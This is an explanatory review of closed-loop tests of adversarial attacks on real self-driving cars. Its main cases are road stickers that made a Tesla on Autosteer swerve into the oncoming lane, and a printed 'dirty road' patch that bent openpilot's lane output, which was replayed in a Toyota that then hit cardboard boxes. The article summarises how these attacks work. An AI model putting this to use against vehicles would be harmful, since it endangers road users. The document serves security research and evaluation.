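# Closed-loop tests of adversarial attacks on real self-driving cars

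## What counts as a closed-loop attack test on a real car

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate or brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which learn from examples and can give badly wrong outputs when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their input. An adversarial attack on a self-driving car aims to cause a wrong driving decision by exploiting this weakness. The attacker changes the car's surroundings, for instance by putting stickers on a sign or marks on the road, or interferes with the signals that reach its sensors.

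In a closed-loop attack test on a real car, the driving system controls a physical vehicle during the attack, and the researchers record what the vehicle does. Studies have described dozens of adversarial attacks on self-driving cars since 2017, but most measured the effect on the software, or on one part of it. Far fewer ran closed-loop tests on real cars. These tests give the most direct evidence on whether an attack can push a car out of its lane or make it brake for no reason. They are also easy to misread, because "the system drove the car" can mean that the system steered and a person did everything else.

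### One turn of the control cycle

A driving system works in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, describe the standard arrangement. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

1. Sensing: cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A satellite receiver and motion sensors supply data on the car's own position and movement.
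2. Perception: software finds lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and signs in the sensor data. A tracker links the detections from one frame to the next, so that the car ahead remains a single object over time. Localization software works out where the vehicle is on a map.
3. Planning: the software predicts where nearby road users will go, then computes a path and a speed.
4. Control: a controller turns the path into commands. Lateral control means steering. Longitudinal control means throttle and brakes.
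5. Movement: the actuators, which are the devices that physically turn the wheels, open the throttle and apply the brakes, carry out the commands.
6. New sensor input: the car is now somewhere else, so its sensors record a different scene from the one they would have recorded had it steered or braked differently.

An attack normally enters at the first step. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of the security of AI components in self-driving cars, found that 63.0% of attacks changed physical objects in the driving environment and 27.8% acted directly on a sensor, for example with laser light or false satellite signals. It also found that 11.1% needed access to the car's software or training data, which makes them closer to conventional hacking. None directly targeted the prediction or planning software. To change how the car moves, an attacker therefore has to cause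 a wrong measurement that no later stage corrects or discards.

Zhang and colleagues trace an attack in which laser pulses fired at a car's LiDAR make it register points where there is nothing, and the detector reports a vehicle. For that detection alone to cause hard braking, the false vehicle has to appear very close, and an attacker has great difficulty placing one within five metres against modern sensors and robust detectors. They consider it more feasible to make the false vehicle appear at medium range and seem to move over many frames. The tracker then accepts it as a persistent object, the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the car's own, and the planner orders hard braking to avoid the predicted collision. If the software combines LiDAR with camera data, the LiDAR error also has to outweigh the cameras' data. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization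 that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, only 4 were tested with such sensor fusion.

A closed-loop test adds the sixth step. An attacker usually prepares a patch or marking in advance, and it stays fixed while the approaching car's view of it keeps changing. Suppose a false lane marking makes a car drift left. Half a second later, its camera sees the marking from further left, perhaps at an angle the attacker never designed it for. The effect may then fade and the car may return to the middle of its lane, or each wrong correction may lead to a larger one until the car crosses the line. Footage from an ordinary drive cannot show which happens, because the camera that recorded it never left the lane.

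### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, researchers record the driving system's outputs but don't use them to control a vehicle. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, describes the usual procedure. Researchers feed the system sensor data from a dataset of expert drives and compare the trajectory it predicts with the one the expert drove. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions take effect immediately and change the input it receives next.

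A test on a real car on a real road can still be open-loop, and a simulator can close the loop without any car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes several papers that claimed a real-world evaluation but whose experiments consisted only of photographing traffic signs from a camera mounted on a human-driven car. It excludes them because no automated vehicle took part and the result was in effect a new dataset. The exclusion seems right, since "real-world" in an abstract often means that the attack was physical, whether or not the car was driving itself.

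Some tests fall in between. Researchers can feed a real car outputs that they recorded or computed beforehand under attack, or surround a real moving car with partly simulated traffic. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for adversarial testing, passes control commands from a simulator to physical vehicles. The term "closed-loop" is too imprecise for such hybrids, so readers need to check which of the six steps above took place in hardware and in real time.

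### Component results and system results

Tests also differ in what researchers measure. Shen and colleagues define component-level evaluation as measuring an attack's effect on the targeted AI component alone, without the rest of the driving software or closed-loop control. Such measurements include the share of frames in which a detector misses a sign, the error in a position estimate, and the error in a predicted steering angle. System-level evaluation measures how the vehicle drives with the full software running and the loop closed.

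*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts typical system-level measures into safety (such as collision rate), functionality (such as the average share of a route completed) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). Safety measures matter most for attack tests, along with rule violations such as crossing a lane line.

Papers use "system-level" in different ways. *AD²* lists a "system level" form of open-loop evaluation, in which researchers run the complete driving system on recorded data and compare its output with the expert's. Shen and colleagues' definition excludes such tests because nothing moves. Their stricter definition is more useful for judging attacks, since it reserves "system-level" for results in which the car had the chance to recover.

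A car can recover from a detector's errors. The detector may miss an object while it is still too far away to require emergency braking. A tracker may also keep following an object through several frames in which the detector lost it. This is largely why, in a simulation by Shen and colleagues, attacks that hid stop signs from the detector mostly failed to make the car run them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still have no effect on a complete driving system. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the main reason in that work was that the attack designs ignored the vehicle's physical properties, such as its limits on braking and steering or the position of its sensors. A high attack success rate against a component is therefore a reason to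 run a driving test, but it cannot replace the test's result.

### Partial and full control

Shen and colleagues divide system-level evaluation into simulation, in which software replaces some or all of the critical elements of the loop, and real-vehicle tests. In a real-vehicle test, the driving system has partial or full closed-loop control of the vehicle while it performs certain driving manoeuvres in the presence of an attack. Full control means steering, throttle and braking, and their example of partial control is steering alone.

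They cite Jing and colleagues (2021), who used false lane markings, as an example of partial control. They cite Nassi and colleagues (2020), who projected images of people and signs, and Sun and colleagues (2021), who created false radar objects, as examples of full control. The definition adds that the attacks are "typically" in the physical world too. A test could therefore use a real car while the researchers insert the attack into its data stream, so a reader needs to check whether the attack was physical as well as whether the car was real.

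The survey's example of partial control is steering, but controlling only speed is partial control too. Adaptive cruise control, a common feature that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, controls the throttle and brakes while a person steers. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an attack on this feature in which a patch on the back of a leading truck, disguised as an advertisement, caused the following vehicle's software to miss the truck or place it too far ahead. A real-car test of such an attack would close the loop for speed but not for steering.

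| Arrangement | What the driving system commands | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| Software run on recorded footage | Nothing | Open loop |
| Camera and software on a car that a person drives | Nothing | Open loop |
| Driving software in a simulator | A simulated vehicle | Closed loop, no real car |
| Real car, person handles the speed | Steering | Closed loop, partial control |
| Real car, person steers | Throttle and brakes | Closed loop, partial control |
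| Real car, system does all the driving | Steering, throttle and brakes | Closed loop, full control |

The table does not show what the attack did. Study summaries tend to blur the distinction between the actuators a system commands and those an attack affects. An attack on a car that fully controls its own driving may affect only its steering or only its braking. For example, a false lane line can bend the car's path while its speed control works as before, or the car can stay in its lane but brake for an obstacle that is not there.

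In a full-control test, the functions that the attacker left alone still work and may help avoid a crash. For example, a car drifting towards a barrier might detect it and brake. In a steering-only test a person sets the speed, so the experiment cannot show whether the system would have slowed down in time. The person may also drive more slowly than the system would have, which could make the attack look less dangerous than it is. A steering-only test therefore gives good evidence that an attack can turn the wheel, but weaker evidence that it would cause a crash. How much weaker depends on the speed and on what else the system could have done.

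### How this relates to the SAE levels

Manufacturers and regulators usually describe driving automation using the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives everywhere). The levels relevant to attack tests are 1, 2 and 4.

A Level 1 system handles either the steering or the throttle and brakes, as lane centring or adaptive cruise control does on its own. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Shen and colleagues classify Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2. Level 4 systems, such as those in robotaxis, drive without a human on standby, but only within set limits, like a mapped district.

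A car's automation level only partly determines whether a test has partial or full control. A Level 1 feature by itself can only produce a partial-control test. A Level 2 car can produce either kind, depending on which functions the researchers switch on and study, which is why a Tesla appears in the literature under steering-only control. A Level 4 system tested as its designers intended has full control, but so does a production car with Level 2 assistance on any motorway, so full control in a test does not show that a car is Level 4.

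Unlike the control categories, the levels account for the role of the human. A Level 2 car is designed to rely on an attentive driver, so if an attack makes it leave its lane, it matters whether that driver could have corrected it. A Level 4 car on public roads has no such backstop, so the same measured sideways movement can have different safety implications in the two cars.

### How often researchers have run such tests

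The best-known count comes from Shen and colleagues, who collected 53 papers from 2017 to 2021. They report that 90.5% of the works had a component-level evaluation and 25.4% (16 of 63) had a system-level one. The total is 63 rather than 53 because it appears to count 54 attacks and 9 defences separately, and some papers contributed more than one. On these figures, 10 of the 63 entries had both kinds of evaluation, 6 had only a system-level one, and 47 (74.6%) had only a component-level one.

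The 25.4% includes tests in simulation. The survey lists eight of its system-level papers under simulation and only three under real vehicles, the same three it uses as examples. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% of papers included any system-level evaluation. Shen and colleagues found such evaluation in 100% of attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. Cost explains part of the gap. They estimate that a suitable vehicle costs about $250,000, excluding the test track and engineering time. The experiments are also dangerous because they are designed to make a car drive incorrectly.

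These figures describe the field in 2021, and later surveys counted differently. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched publications from January 2017 to January 2024, began with 9,748 papers, and kept 21 that attacked a deep-learning component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones, and most of the work took place in simulators. Because the survey included only papers with system-level failures, it cannot provide a new percentage to compare with the 25.4%. It includes Jing's and Nassi's attacks but not Sun's radar attack, possibly because it excluded attacks that disturb a sensor without involving a deep-learning model.

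So the share may have risen since 2021, but neither the taxonomy nor the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues measures it. The complaint persists in recent papers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, from March 2026, still gives the need for closed-loop evaluation on hardware as a central motivation. *AD²*, from February 2026, describes real-vehicle testing as expensive and perhaps unable to cover enough scenarios, and runs its own closed-loop tests in simulation.

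### Networks that drive from end to end

The six-step cycle assumes a modular system, with separate software for perception, planning and control. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. Shen and colleagues covered end-to-end designs only briefly. They wrote in 2022 that industry preferred modular systems because engineers can debug and interpret them more easily and add fixed safety rules, while end-to-end designs were "only for demonstration purposes".

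This is out of date as a description of research. In the taxonomy of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, 7 of the 21 papers attack end-to-end models, the second most common target after perception modules, with 13. Some of the difference lies in labelling. The older survey classifies an attack on automated lane centring by Sato and colleagues (2021) as lane detection, while the newer one classifies it as end-to-end. A table in the taxonomy also gives openpilot, a driver-assistance system, as an example of an end-to-end network. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues compiled that table with a language model and checked it by hand. Shen and colleagues had listed openpilot among the Level 2 systems already available for consumer vehicles, so if the newer label is correct, "demonstration" was too narrow a word even in 2022.

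Surveys still differ on how to treat end-to-end driving. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their 2025 survey as an "unusual" architecture. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, treats it as a large field of its own but finds that the public evidence for its safety still consists mainly of benchmark results and that formal verification lags far behind. Publication counts don't show how many cars on the road depend on such networks.

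The same definitions apply to attack tests, but a component-level result can look like driving behaviour because an end-to-end network may output a steering angle. If a paper reports that a roadside billboard shifted the predicted angle, the result is still open-loop unless that angle turned a wheel and changed the next camera image. The 2026 survey also predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need runtime mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner. If a test car has such a mechanism, the test report should state whether it was switched on, because it might stop a dangerous command that the network alone would have sent to the wheels.

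## Steering only: false lane markings and a Tesla

Shen and colleagues illustrate partial control with a trial in which a Tesla followed false lane markings across a junction and into the oncoming lane. Two linked publications describe the attack. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is a report by Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account, with an automated search for effective markings and some measurements from the road.

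The two publications do not independently confirm each other. Five of the eight people who wrote the later paper, including Jing, listed the lab as an affiliation. Both teams used a Tesla Model S 75 with hardware version 2.5 for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and software version 2018.6.1, from early 2018. Their road trials took place at similar junctions, had the same outcome, and may have been the same drives.

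The 2019 report covered two other experiments. In one, the lab started the car's automatic wipers by showing a picture on a screen in front of the car. In the other, researchers broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a gamepad. Unlike the lane trial, the gamepad demonstration was conventional hacking, because the researchers sent steering commands directly and the car's perception software played no part. The lane attack needs no access to the target car's computer. An attacker would only need another car with the same lane software to prepare the markings.

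### From lane lines to a steering angle

A lane-keeping function steers a car so that it stays between two lines. In a simple version, the software estimates where the left and right lines are, treats the midpoint between them as the path to follow, and turns the wheel to bring the car back to that path. If we measure sideways positions from the middle of the car and count left as positive, the rule is:

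target position = (position of left line + position of right line) / 2

In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a centred car has lines at +1.8 and −1.8 metres, so the target is 0 and the wheel stays straight. If the software places the left line a metre too far to the left, at +2.8, the target moves to +0.5 and the car steers half a metre left of centre. Practical controllers also use the direction and curvature of the lines ahead, and limit how sharply the wheel can turn.

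Tencent Keen Security Lab worked out much of Tesla's version by reverse engineering, or reconstructing how a program works without its source code. A large neural network processed the camera image for many tasks at once, including lane detection. For lanes, it produced a second image in which each point's brightness represented the network's confidence that a lane line was there. Jing and colleagues covered the car's three forward cameras in different combinations and found that only the main one affected this lane image.

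Other software then grouped the bright points into lines, discarded those it classed as false detections and determined the type of each remaining line. It used the results to update a map of the car's surroundings, along with a history of earlier lanes. The controller located the car in this map and calculated where the car should go. A separate program converted the controller's output into a message containing a steering angle, and a gateway chip passed the message to the electric power steering unit, which turned the wheels.

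The lab did not analyse the controller. It reasoned that anyone who could manipulate the sensor input could change the car's path, so the controller's inner workings mattered little for the attack. The midpoint formula therefore only illustrates the principle, and Tesla's calculation may have been different.

### Why the car followed a false line

Roads are full of cracks, stains and repair marks that a lane-keeping system has to ignore. The Tesla's system still mistook a few stickers for a lane marking, and the lab's failed attempts to hide a real line help explain why.

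The researchers first altered camera images digitally. Strong noise over the left lane line made the line disappear from the software's output, but weaker noise barely changed the output. They then put patches around a line on a real road. The left line vanished from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that they thought a driver would notice it. They concluded the lane detector was robust, and suspected Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

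A detector that can recover a worn line from a few fragments has to accept weak evidence, so Jing and colleagues instead gave it fragments of a line that did not exist. They call the detector "over-sensitive" and attribute the attack's success to this sensitivity rather than to any weakness at finding lanes. The stickers looked enough like pieces of lane paint to pass the software's checks, whereas most stains and cracks don't.

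The location also mattered, because both teams ran their road trials at a junction, where the painted lines stop and start again on the other side. In that short gap, the software had little else to follow, so the stickers could supply a line. On an ordinary stretch of road, the software would also have had two clearly painted lines to follow.

Finally, nothing in the system rejected a line that led to the wrong side of the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab concluded that the car had based its driving decision solely on lane recognition from camera images. The car's behaviour makes this plausible, but the lab had not analysed the controller and was inferring from a single road layout. The system may have made other checks that did not stop the car on that road.

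### Findings from images fed into the computer

Jing and colleagues made most of their measurements without driving the car. They copied images from its camera, added markings digitally, and fed the altered images to the car's own lane-detection software. These were open-loop component tests, but they were more realistic than running a similar network on a laptop because they used the exact software Tesla had installed.

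To compare markings, they computed a score:

score = visibility of the false lane in the output / visibility of the marking in the input

The numerator is the total brightness of the points that make up the false lane in the software's output. The denominator is the total brightness that the marking added to the camera image. A high score means that a faint marking produced a strong false lane, and a marking that produced no false lane scores zero.

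The researchers tested five scenes, including outdoor ground in different light, an underground garage and a corner with dirty ground. None of the original images produced a lane on the side where they wanted one, but all five did after the search for effective markings. The scores ranged from about 108 on the dirty ground to 579 on clean, bright ground with no distracting objects in view. The garage, also clean and uncluttered, scored 563.

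These scores cannot be converted into metres of sideways movement, and there is no known score above which the car starts to steer. Because the score is a ratio, a very faint marking can score higher than a bolder one that produces a stronger false lane. The image tests showed that the software would detect a false lane in a range of scenes, which made a road test worthwhile.

The team next put real stickers on the ground and drove the car towards them, from 15 metres away to 3 metres, while recording 60 frames of lane output. They varied the number of stickers, their angle and the lighting. The software detected a false lane in both bright and dark conditions, and a single sticker was enough. The attack therefore works in a wider range of lighting than projected lane lines, which need darkness. Although the car, road and markings were all real, this experiment was also open-loop, because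 the researchers measured the detector's output and not where the car went.

### Findings with the car steering itself

For the closed-loop trials, the researchers put stickers at a junction, switched on Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering function, and let the car drive across.

| | Tencent Keen Security Lab | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Tesla Model S 75, Autopilot hardware 2.5 | Tesla Model S 75, Autopilot hardware 2.5 |
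| Software | 2018.6.1 | 2018.6.1 |
| Speed | Not stated | Average above 40 km/h |
| Layout | Intersection with small stickers on the ground | Crossroads where the lane lines stop |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Driver | Autosteer on, driver's actions not stated | Autosteer on, no human operation during the swerve |
| Result | Car entered the opposite lane, distance not stated | Car moved 5.1 metres and entered the opposite lane |

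Jing and colleagues describe the drive in four stages, each with the camera image and the lane output. At first the car was on the right-hand side of the road, and the software correctly treated the centre line as the left edge of its lane. Just before the crossroads, the software detected the stickers as a lane line and the car began to swerve left. As the car continued to the left, the software identified the centre line as the right edge of its lane. The car then kept driving in the lane for oncoming traffic, having moved 5.1 metres sideways, more than two and a half times its own width.

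By the end, the stickers probably no longer affected the steering. The car was on the wrong side of a real centre line, and a lane-keeping system follows real lane markings as steadily in the wrong lane as in the correct one. So the error grew instead of fading, which a test on recorded footage could not have shown.

The main weakness is that neither team reports how many times the car crossed the junction, or whether it ever ignored the stickers and drove straight on. The trials show that the attack can work, but not how often, which makes the risk hard to judge.

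Neither team describes driving through the same junction without the stickers for comparison. A few such drives would have taken little effort and settled whether the stickers caused the swerving, since a lane-keeping system may wander where the lines stop even if nobody has tampered with the road. That explanation is unlikely for the drive by Jing and colleagues, because the false line appeared in their recorded lane output when the car began to swerve.

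### Was it really steering only?

The published details of the trial by Jing and colleagues suggest that no person was controlling the accelerator and brakes. Shen and colleagues label the trial "steering only", but if that describes what the driving system controlled, a person must have controlled the speed.

Jing and colleagues state that there was no human operation while the car crossed the junction at an average of more than 40 km/h. If this includes the pedals, adaptive cruise control, which is part of Autopilot, was probably maintaining the speed. Reverse engineering by Tencent Keen Security Lab supports this. The lab found that the message carrying the steering angle was designed for use during either adaptive cruise control or automatic parking, and the car was moving too fast to be parking.

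So cruise control was probably active, although neither team says so, and "no human operation" could conceivably refer to the steering wheel alone. If it was active, the system commanded steering, throttle and braking, which would make this a full-control test by the survey's definition. "Steering only" would then describe what the attack affected and what the researchers measured, but not everything the system commanded.

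It is also unknown whether the attack changed the car's speed. The only published speed is an average, which would be about the same whether the car slowed a little during the swerve or kept a constant speed. A plot of speed against time would have settled this and helped to show whether cruise control was on.

The trial directly shows only that the car left its lane. Jing and colleagues add that the car might hit oncoming traffic, but they do not report an oncoming vehicle in the trial, so the car's collision-avoidance functions had nothing to respond to. If a vehicle had been coming, the Tesla might have warned the driver, braked or done nothing. Testing this would have required an obstacle in the opposite lane, such as a soft dummy car.

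Even successful braking might not have prevented a head-on crash. Stopping in time is enough to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, but a car stopped in the wrong lane still depends on the oncoming driver to avoid it. The trial doesn't show whether the Tesla would have braked or how much braking would have helped.

### Tesla's response and the role of the driver

Tesla did not dispute that the markings changed the car's behaviour, but called the lane result "not a real-world concern" in a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. It argued that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla is quoted praising the effort and skill behind the report but saying it did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme,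 which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual" on Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post.

The lab published Tesla's statement without a rebuttal. Two years later, Jing and colleagues reported that Tesla had confirmed the effect, repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix it. The researchers did not answer Tesla directly, but their discussion of the attack's limitations challenges the company's reliance on the driver in two ways.

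The researchers argue that drivers are likely to pay less attention when the car steers itself and may overlook small marks on the road. This is reasonable, although the statistics they cite concern distracted driving in general. Their claim that the stickers are hard to notice rests on their own judgement and a photograph of the driver's view. They did not test whether drivers unaware of the experiment would spot the stickers, and they concede that someone who knew of the attack and watched the road closely might.

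They also argue that the driver would not have time to intervene. At about 40 km/h, they write, the car takes 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, while drivers take between 1.20 and 1.35 seconds to react to an unexpected event.

However, the 0.918 seconds looks like a calculation rather than a timing from the video. A car at 40 km/h covers 10.2 metres in that time, so to end up 5.1 metres to the side, it would have to travel at 30 degrees to its lane from the start. A real car starts out pointing straight ahead and has to turn. To move that far sideways in time, it would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12.1 metres per second squared, which is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide.

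More realistically, at a steady sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a firm swerve, the same movement takes about 1.8 seconds. If the driver reacted after 1.3 seconds, the car would already be about 2.5 metres off course. The reaction times come from research on braking, though, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might resist an unwanted turn sooner. By these estimates, an attentive driver could probably stop the car from continuing down the wrong lane, but might not keep it from entering that lane.

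Tesla's answer is therefore a better response to the claim that the attack would cause a crash than to the finding that the car left its lane. It also applies only to cars that a person must supervise.

### Later Tesla software

The trial results describe a version of Autopilot that is now more than eight years old. Jing and colleagues wrote that they would later check whether Tesla had adopted any countermeasure, but there appears to be no published repeat of the trial on a later version. Jing's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, includes the lane study as one of three projects, but its table of contents lists no retest on newer Tesla software.

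Tesla released fixes connected with this research that make it harder to break into the computer. The 2019 report describes how the lab gained control of the Autopilot computer, and notes that Tesla closed this hole in its 2018.24 release. Responding to the gamepad demonstration, Tesla's statement also mentioned security updates from 2017 and 2018. These fixes don't directly affect how the car interprets marks on a road, so they are not evidence that later versions would ignore the stickers.

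Tesla's perception software has changed a good deal since then, however. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, report that Tesla moved to a new vision-based detection system in 2022. They compared forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in cars from 2018 to 2020 under different software versions, and found that the warnings were consistent across all of them. The lane attack still lacks a comparison like this, since their study measured how the cars responded to a collision risk ahead and not whether they would follow a false line.

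## Replaying an attack inside a car: the dirty road patch

The stickers in the Tesla attack lay at a junction, where the painted lane lines stop. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case, a road with intact lane lines. Their attack is a printed patch on the road that looks like a stained asphalt repair. The real lane lines stay visible, but the patch's pale stains make a lane detector output lines that bend to one side. They attacked openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that runs on a dashcam-like device and worked with more than 80 car models at the time.

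The researchers tested the patch on recorded driving scenes and then in a driving simulator. Finally, they replayed the lane detector's outputs from the simulator inside a real Toyota to find out what the wrong lane output would do to a car on the road. This is an example of trace injection. They never placed the patch itself in front of a moving car.

### Why the patch has to work for many frames

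The lane network in openpilot processes 20 camera images a second. The software can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between one image and the next. For such small angles, the car's sideways movement is roughly:

sideways movement = (distance travelled)² × front-wheel angle / (2 × wheelbase)

At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels about 1 metre between images. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel 1.25 degrees turns the front wheels by about 0.0015 radians. Over that metre, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase moves about 0.3 millimetres sideways, the same figure Sato and colleagues give.

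A patch that fools the network for a single image is therefore harmless. To design one that keeps working during the swerve, the researchers had to generate the images the camera would record. They calculated the car's new position with a simple motion model, then shifted and rotated images from a normal drive to match it.

### Results in 80 recorded scenes

The first test used the same technique. Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from a public collection of drives in California by a person in a Toyota RAV4. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, which made 80 scenarios. The loop was closed in a limited sense because steering decisions affected later images, but the car was simulated with a set of equations.

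An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. The distance it had to move was:

required movement = (lane width − car width) / 2

This came to 0.735 metres on highways and 0.285 metres on local roads. The least conspicuous version of the patch succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%) and took 0.903 seconds on average when it worked. Two versions that were more visible succeeded in all 80 and were slightly faster. Moving 0.735 metres in 0.903 seconds requires a steady sideways acceleration of only about 1.8 metres per second squared, so these times are physically plausible, unlike the one Jing and colleagues published for the Tesla.

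The 2.5-second limit is an average driver reaction time from a California handbook for commercial drivers. It is about twice the figure Jing and colleagues used, but the simulated car reached the lane line before a driver would have reacted on either estimate. However, the driver may still have time to steer back and avoid a crash after the car touches the line, unless there is an obstacle right beside the lane.

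Sato and colleagues also compared the patch with false lane lines like those in the Tesla attack. When both were limited to 12 metres of road, the patch succeeded in 66.25% of cases and the drawn lines in 2.5%. With 36 metres, the figures were 100% and 53.75%. The Tesla stickers covered less than 5 metres, so they would probably have had little effect on an ordinary marked road, although this comparison used openpilot, not Tesla's software.

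The team also checked whether drivers would notice the patch, which the Tesla researchers had not done. They showed 100 people still images online and asked when they would take over from the lane-centring system. Fewer than 15% chose to take over at 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the line for the two less conspicuous versions, about the same as for a plain repair patch. But looking at stills is very different from sitting in a moving car, and the researchers had excluded anyone who wanted to take over on a clean road.

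### A printed road and a simulated crash

The patch in the recorded scenes was digital. To check whether a printed one would also work, the researchers built a paper road at 1:12 scale and placed openpilot's own camera in front of it on a tripod. The software's steering command was 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees expected from the design.

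The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux. The brightest matched a cloudy midday. Bright sunlight is about 90 times as strong, so the test left out a common driving condition. The test was also open-loop, because the steering commands did not move anything.

The simulator added a complete virtual car and obstacles it could hit. In a highway scenario at 65 mph, a concrete barrier stood to the left of the lane, and in a local-road scenario at 45 mph, a truck approached in the opposite lane. The attacked car hit the barrier or truck in every run. openpilot controlled only the steering, while a separate program held the speed steady. The simulation had no emergency braking or collision warning, so Sato and colleagues used the Toyota to test whether a real car's safety features would prevent the crash.

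### Trace injection step by step

1. Before the drive, the researchers ran openpilot in the simulator at 28 mph (45 km/h) under attack and saved the lane network's outputs. For each image, these described the left line, the right line and a predicted path, with confidence values.
2. They installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and changed its code so that the saved outputs replaced the live ones during an attack run.
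3. The rest of openpilot worked as usual. It combined the replayed lines and path into a desired path, then calculated a steering angle using the car's actual speed and current steering angle.
4. openpilot sent the steering commands to the car, and the wheels turned. Its cruise control was also on, and the car travelled at about 28 mph.
5. The Camry veered out of its lane and its camera recorded the changing view, but the new images had no effect on the lane output.

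In the trace injection test, the camera therefore had no effect on the lane output. The car received the saved outputs whatever it did, so it could not find the real lane again. In a genuine attack, a Camry that turned less sharply than the simulated car would see the patch from a different angle, and the lane network might then produce a larger error, a smaller one or a correct result.

Other parts of the loop were closed. The steering calculation responded to the car's real motion, and Toyota's collision warning and emergency braking received live data from their own sensors. The experiment was therefore a closed-loop test of collision avoidance, but not of the patch's effect on lane detection.

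### Why the patch stayed off the road

Sato and colleagues had no access to a private test track, and considered it neither legal nor ethical to put the patch on a public road and drive over it. They drove the Camry on a rarely used dead-end road, but sticking down a patch and cleaning it up there could still have obstructed other drivers. They were also concerned about safety because openpilot would not engage in the Camry below 28 mph.

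They also argued that tests on the paper road had already shown that a printed patch could produce the intended lane output. In *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a February 2021 workshop paper, Sato, Shen and colleagues add that trace injection is common practice in such tests.

The practical reasons are convincing, but the paper road is weak support for the replay. It showed that the camera responded to a printed patch from a range of fixed positions, but it didn't show that a moving car would produce the same sequence of outputs as the simulator. The printed patch also represented one only 12 metres long, compared with 24 to 36 metres in the recorded scenes and 70 metres in the published simulation. If the replayed outputs came from the 70-metre version, they represented a patch nearly six times as long as the one tested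 on the paper road.

On the website for *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the researchers answer "No" to the question of whether they confirmed the attack end to end with a real vehicle. The 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues leaves the study out of its three examples of real-vehicle evaluation, even though Shen was a lead author of both. The omission fits the survey's definition, since the patch itself was absent from the test.

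### Ten runs past cardboard boxes

The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the Camry's lane to represent a barrier or an oncoming obstacle. They made ten daylight runs with the attack and ten without it. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attack runs, five times with its front and five with its side. Without the attack, it stayed in its lane and never touched them.

The normal runs are a useful control that the published accounts of the Tesla trial lack. They show that the replayed outputs caused the swerve. But once openpilot had received several seconds of lane data curving to the left, it would have been surprising if the car had gone straight on. The more informative result is how the four assistance features behaved:

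| Feature | Supplied by | Behaviour in the ten attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | openpilot | Never triggered |
| Adaptive cruise control | openpilot | Did not change the speed |
| Forward collision warning | Toyota | Triggered in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Toyota | Never triggered |

The lane departure warning relied on the same lane output as the steering, which is a design weakness because an error in the lane network can mislead both. But the result was almost inevitable in this experiment, since the warning also received the replayed data. With a real patch, the live output might have shown the car crossing a line during the swerve.

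Cruise control detected no vehicle ahead to follow, so nothing triggered it to slow down. That is how it should work, and it is little evidence of whether the system would respond to a car or truck.

The collision warning came too late to prevent a crash. At 28 mph, a car travels just under 6 metres in 0.46 seconds, but it needs about 10 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. Had the brakes been fully applied at the moment of the warning, the Camry would still have hit the boxes at about 18 mph. The warnings show that Toyota's system could detect the boxes, at least in some runs.

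Sato and colleagues describe the lack of emergency braking as a "100% false negative rate". They note that, according to the Camry's manual, the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious, because unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. The boxes were also beside the lane and in the car's path only once it swerved, which left the system very little time to recognise the danger.

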